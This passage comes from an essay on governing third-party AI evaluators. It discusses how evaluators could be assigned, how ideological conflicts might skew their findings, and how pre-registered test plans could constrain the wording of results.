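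Scholl argues that if any such fund assigned evaluators at random, they would have less reason to improve their methods, and competition to improve was supposed to be the main advantage of private verifiers. Kalkar and colleagues would keep some competition but change who judges it. Evaluators would submit plans to the fund, which would reject technically inadequate ones before comparing costs. Evaluators whose past work had stood up well to review would get more assignments. This answers Scholl fairly well as long as the fund can recognise good work. In Gujarat, the researchers could pay for accuracy because engineers remeasured the same chimneys, but AI evaluators don't yet have an equally trusted second measurement.

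### Evaluators with strong convictions

Evaluators could also be too hard on developers. An evaluator who believes that advanced AI may kill everyone has a reason to read an unclear result as alarming, and may have donors who agree. In the example, such an evaluator might write "substantially helps" and leave out the one-in-eight chance of a fluke. If the developer then cut off access, the evaluator's standing with supporters might even improve.

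Kalkar and colleagues observe that disclosure and recusal can deal with financial conflicts of interest, but that ideological conflicts are harder to identify. They cite a Center for Democracy and Technology report that describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff, who often think about AI risks in similar ways. This could make evaluators too lenient as well as too harsh, since evaluators and staff who share a fear of catastrophe may also be friends. Kalkar and colleagues have an interest too, because some of them run organisations that assess the everyday uses of AI they want evaluators to cover. They argue mostly from who works in the field, not from examples of slanted findings, and they call for research on how convictions affect evaluators' judgement.

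A guaranteed right of access would make this problem worse, because a developer could no longer turn away an evaluator that it thought was biased. Kalkar and colleagues would let a company challenge an evaluator over a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but not choose a replacement. A conflict that comes from an evaluator's convictions is harder to document than one that comes from owning shares. Excluding everyone who has such convictions would also be a mistake, since many people learn to test for a danger because they are worried about it. Kalkar and colleagues accept that a neutral evaluator can have views, as long as those views don't settle the finding in advance.

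A code could solve part of the problem by requiring evaluators to record their plans before testing, which Kalkar and colleagues also recommend. The nonprofit's plan might have said that it would write "substantially helps" only if chance would produce the result less than one time in twenty. It would then have had to use a weaker phrase or test more volunteers, regardless of its fears about AI. If the result had met that threshold, the developer could not have negotiated weaker wording. But somebody still has to decide which dangers to test for, and evaluators who worry most about catastrophes will tend to plan tests for those. Kalkar and colleagues would leave that choice to lawmakers.
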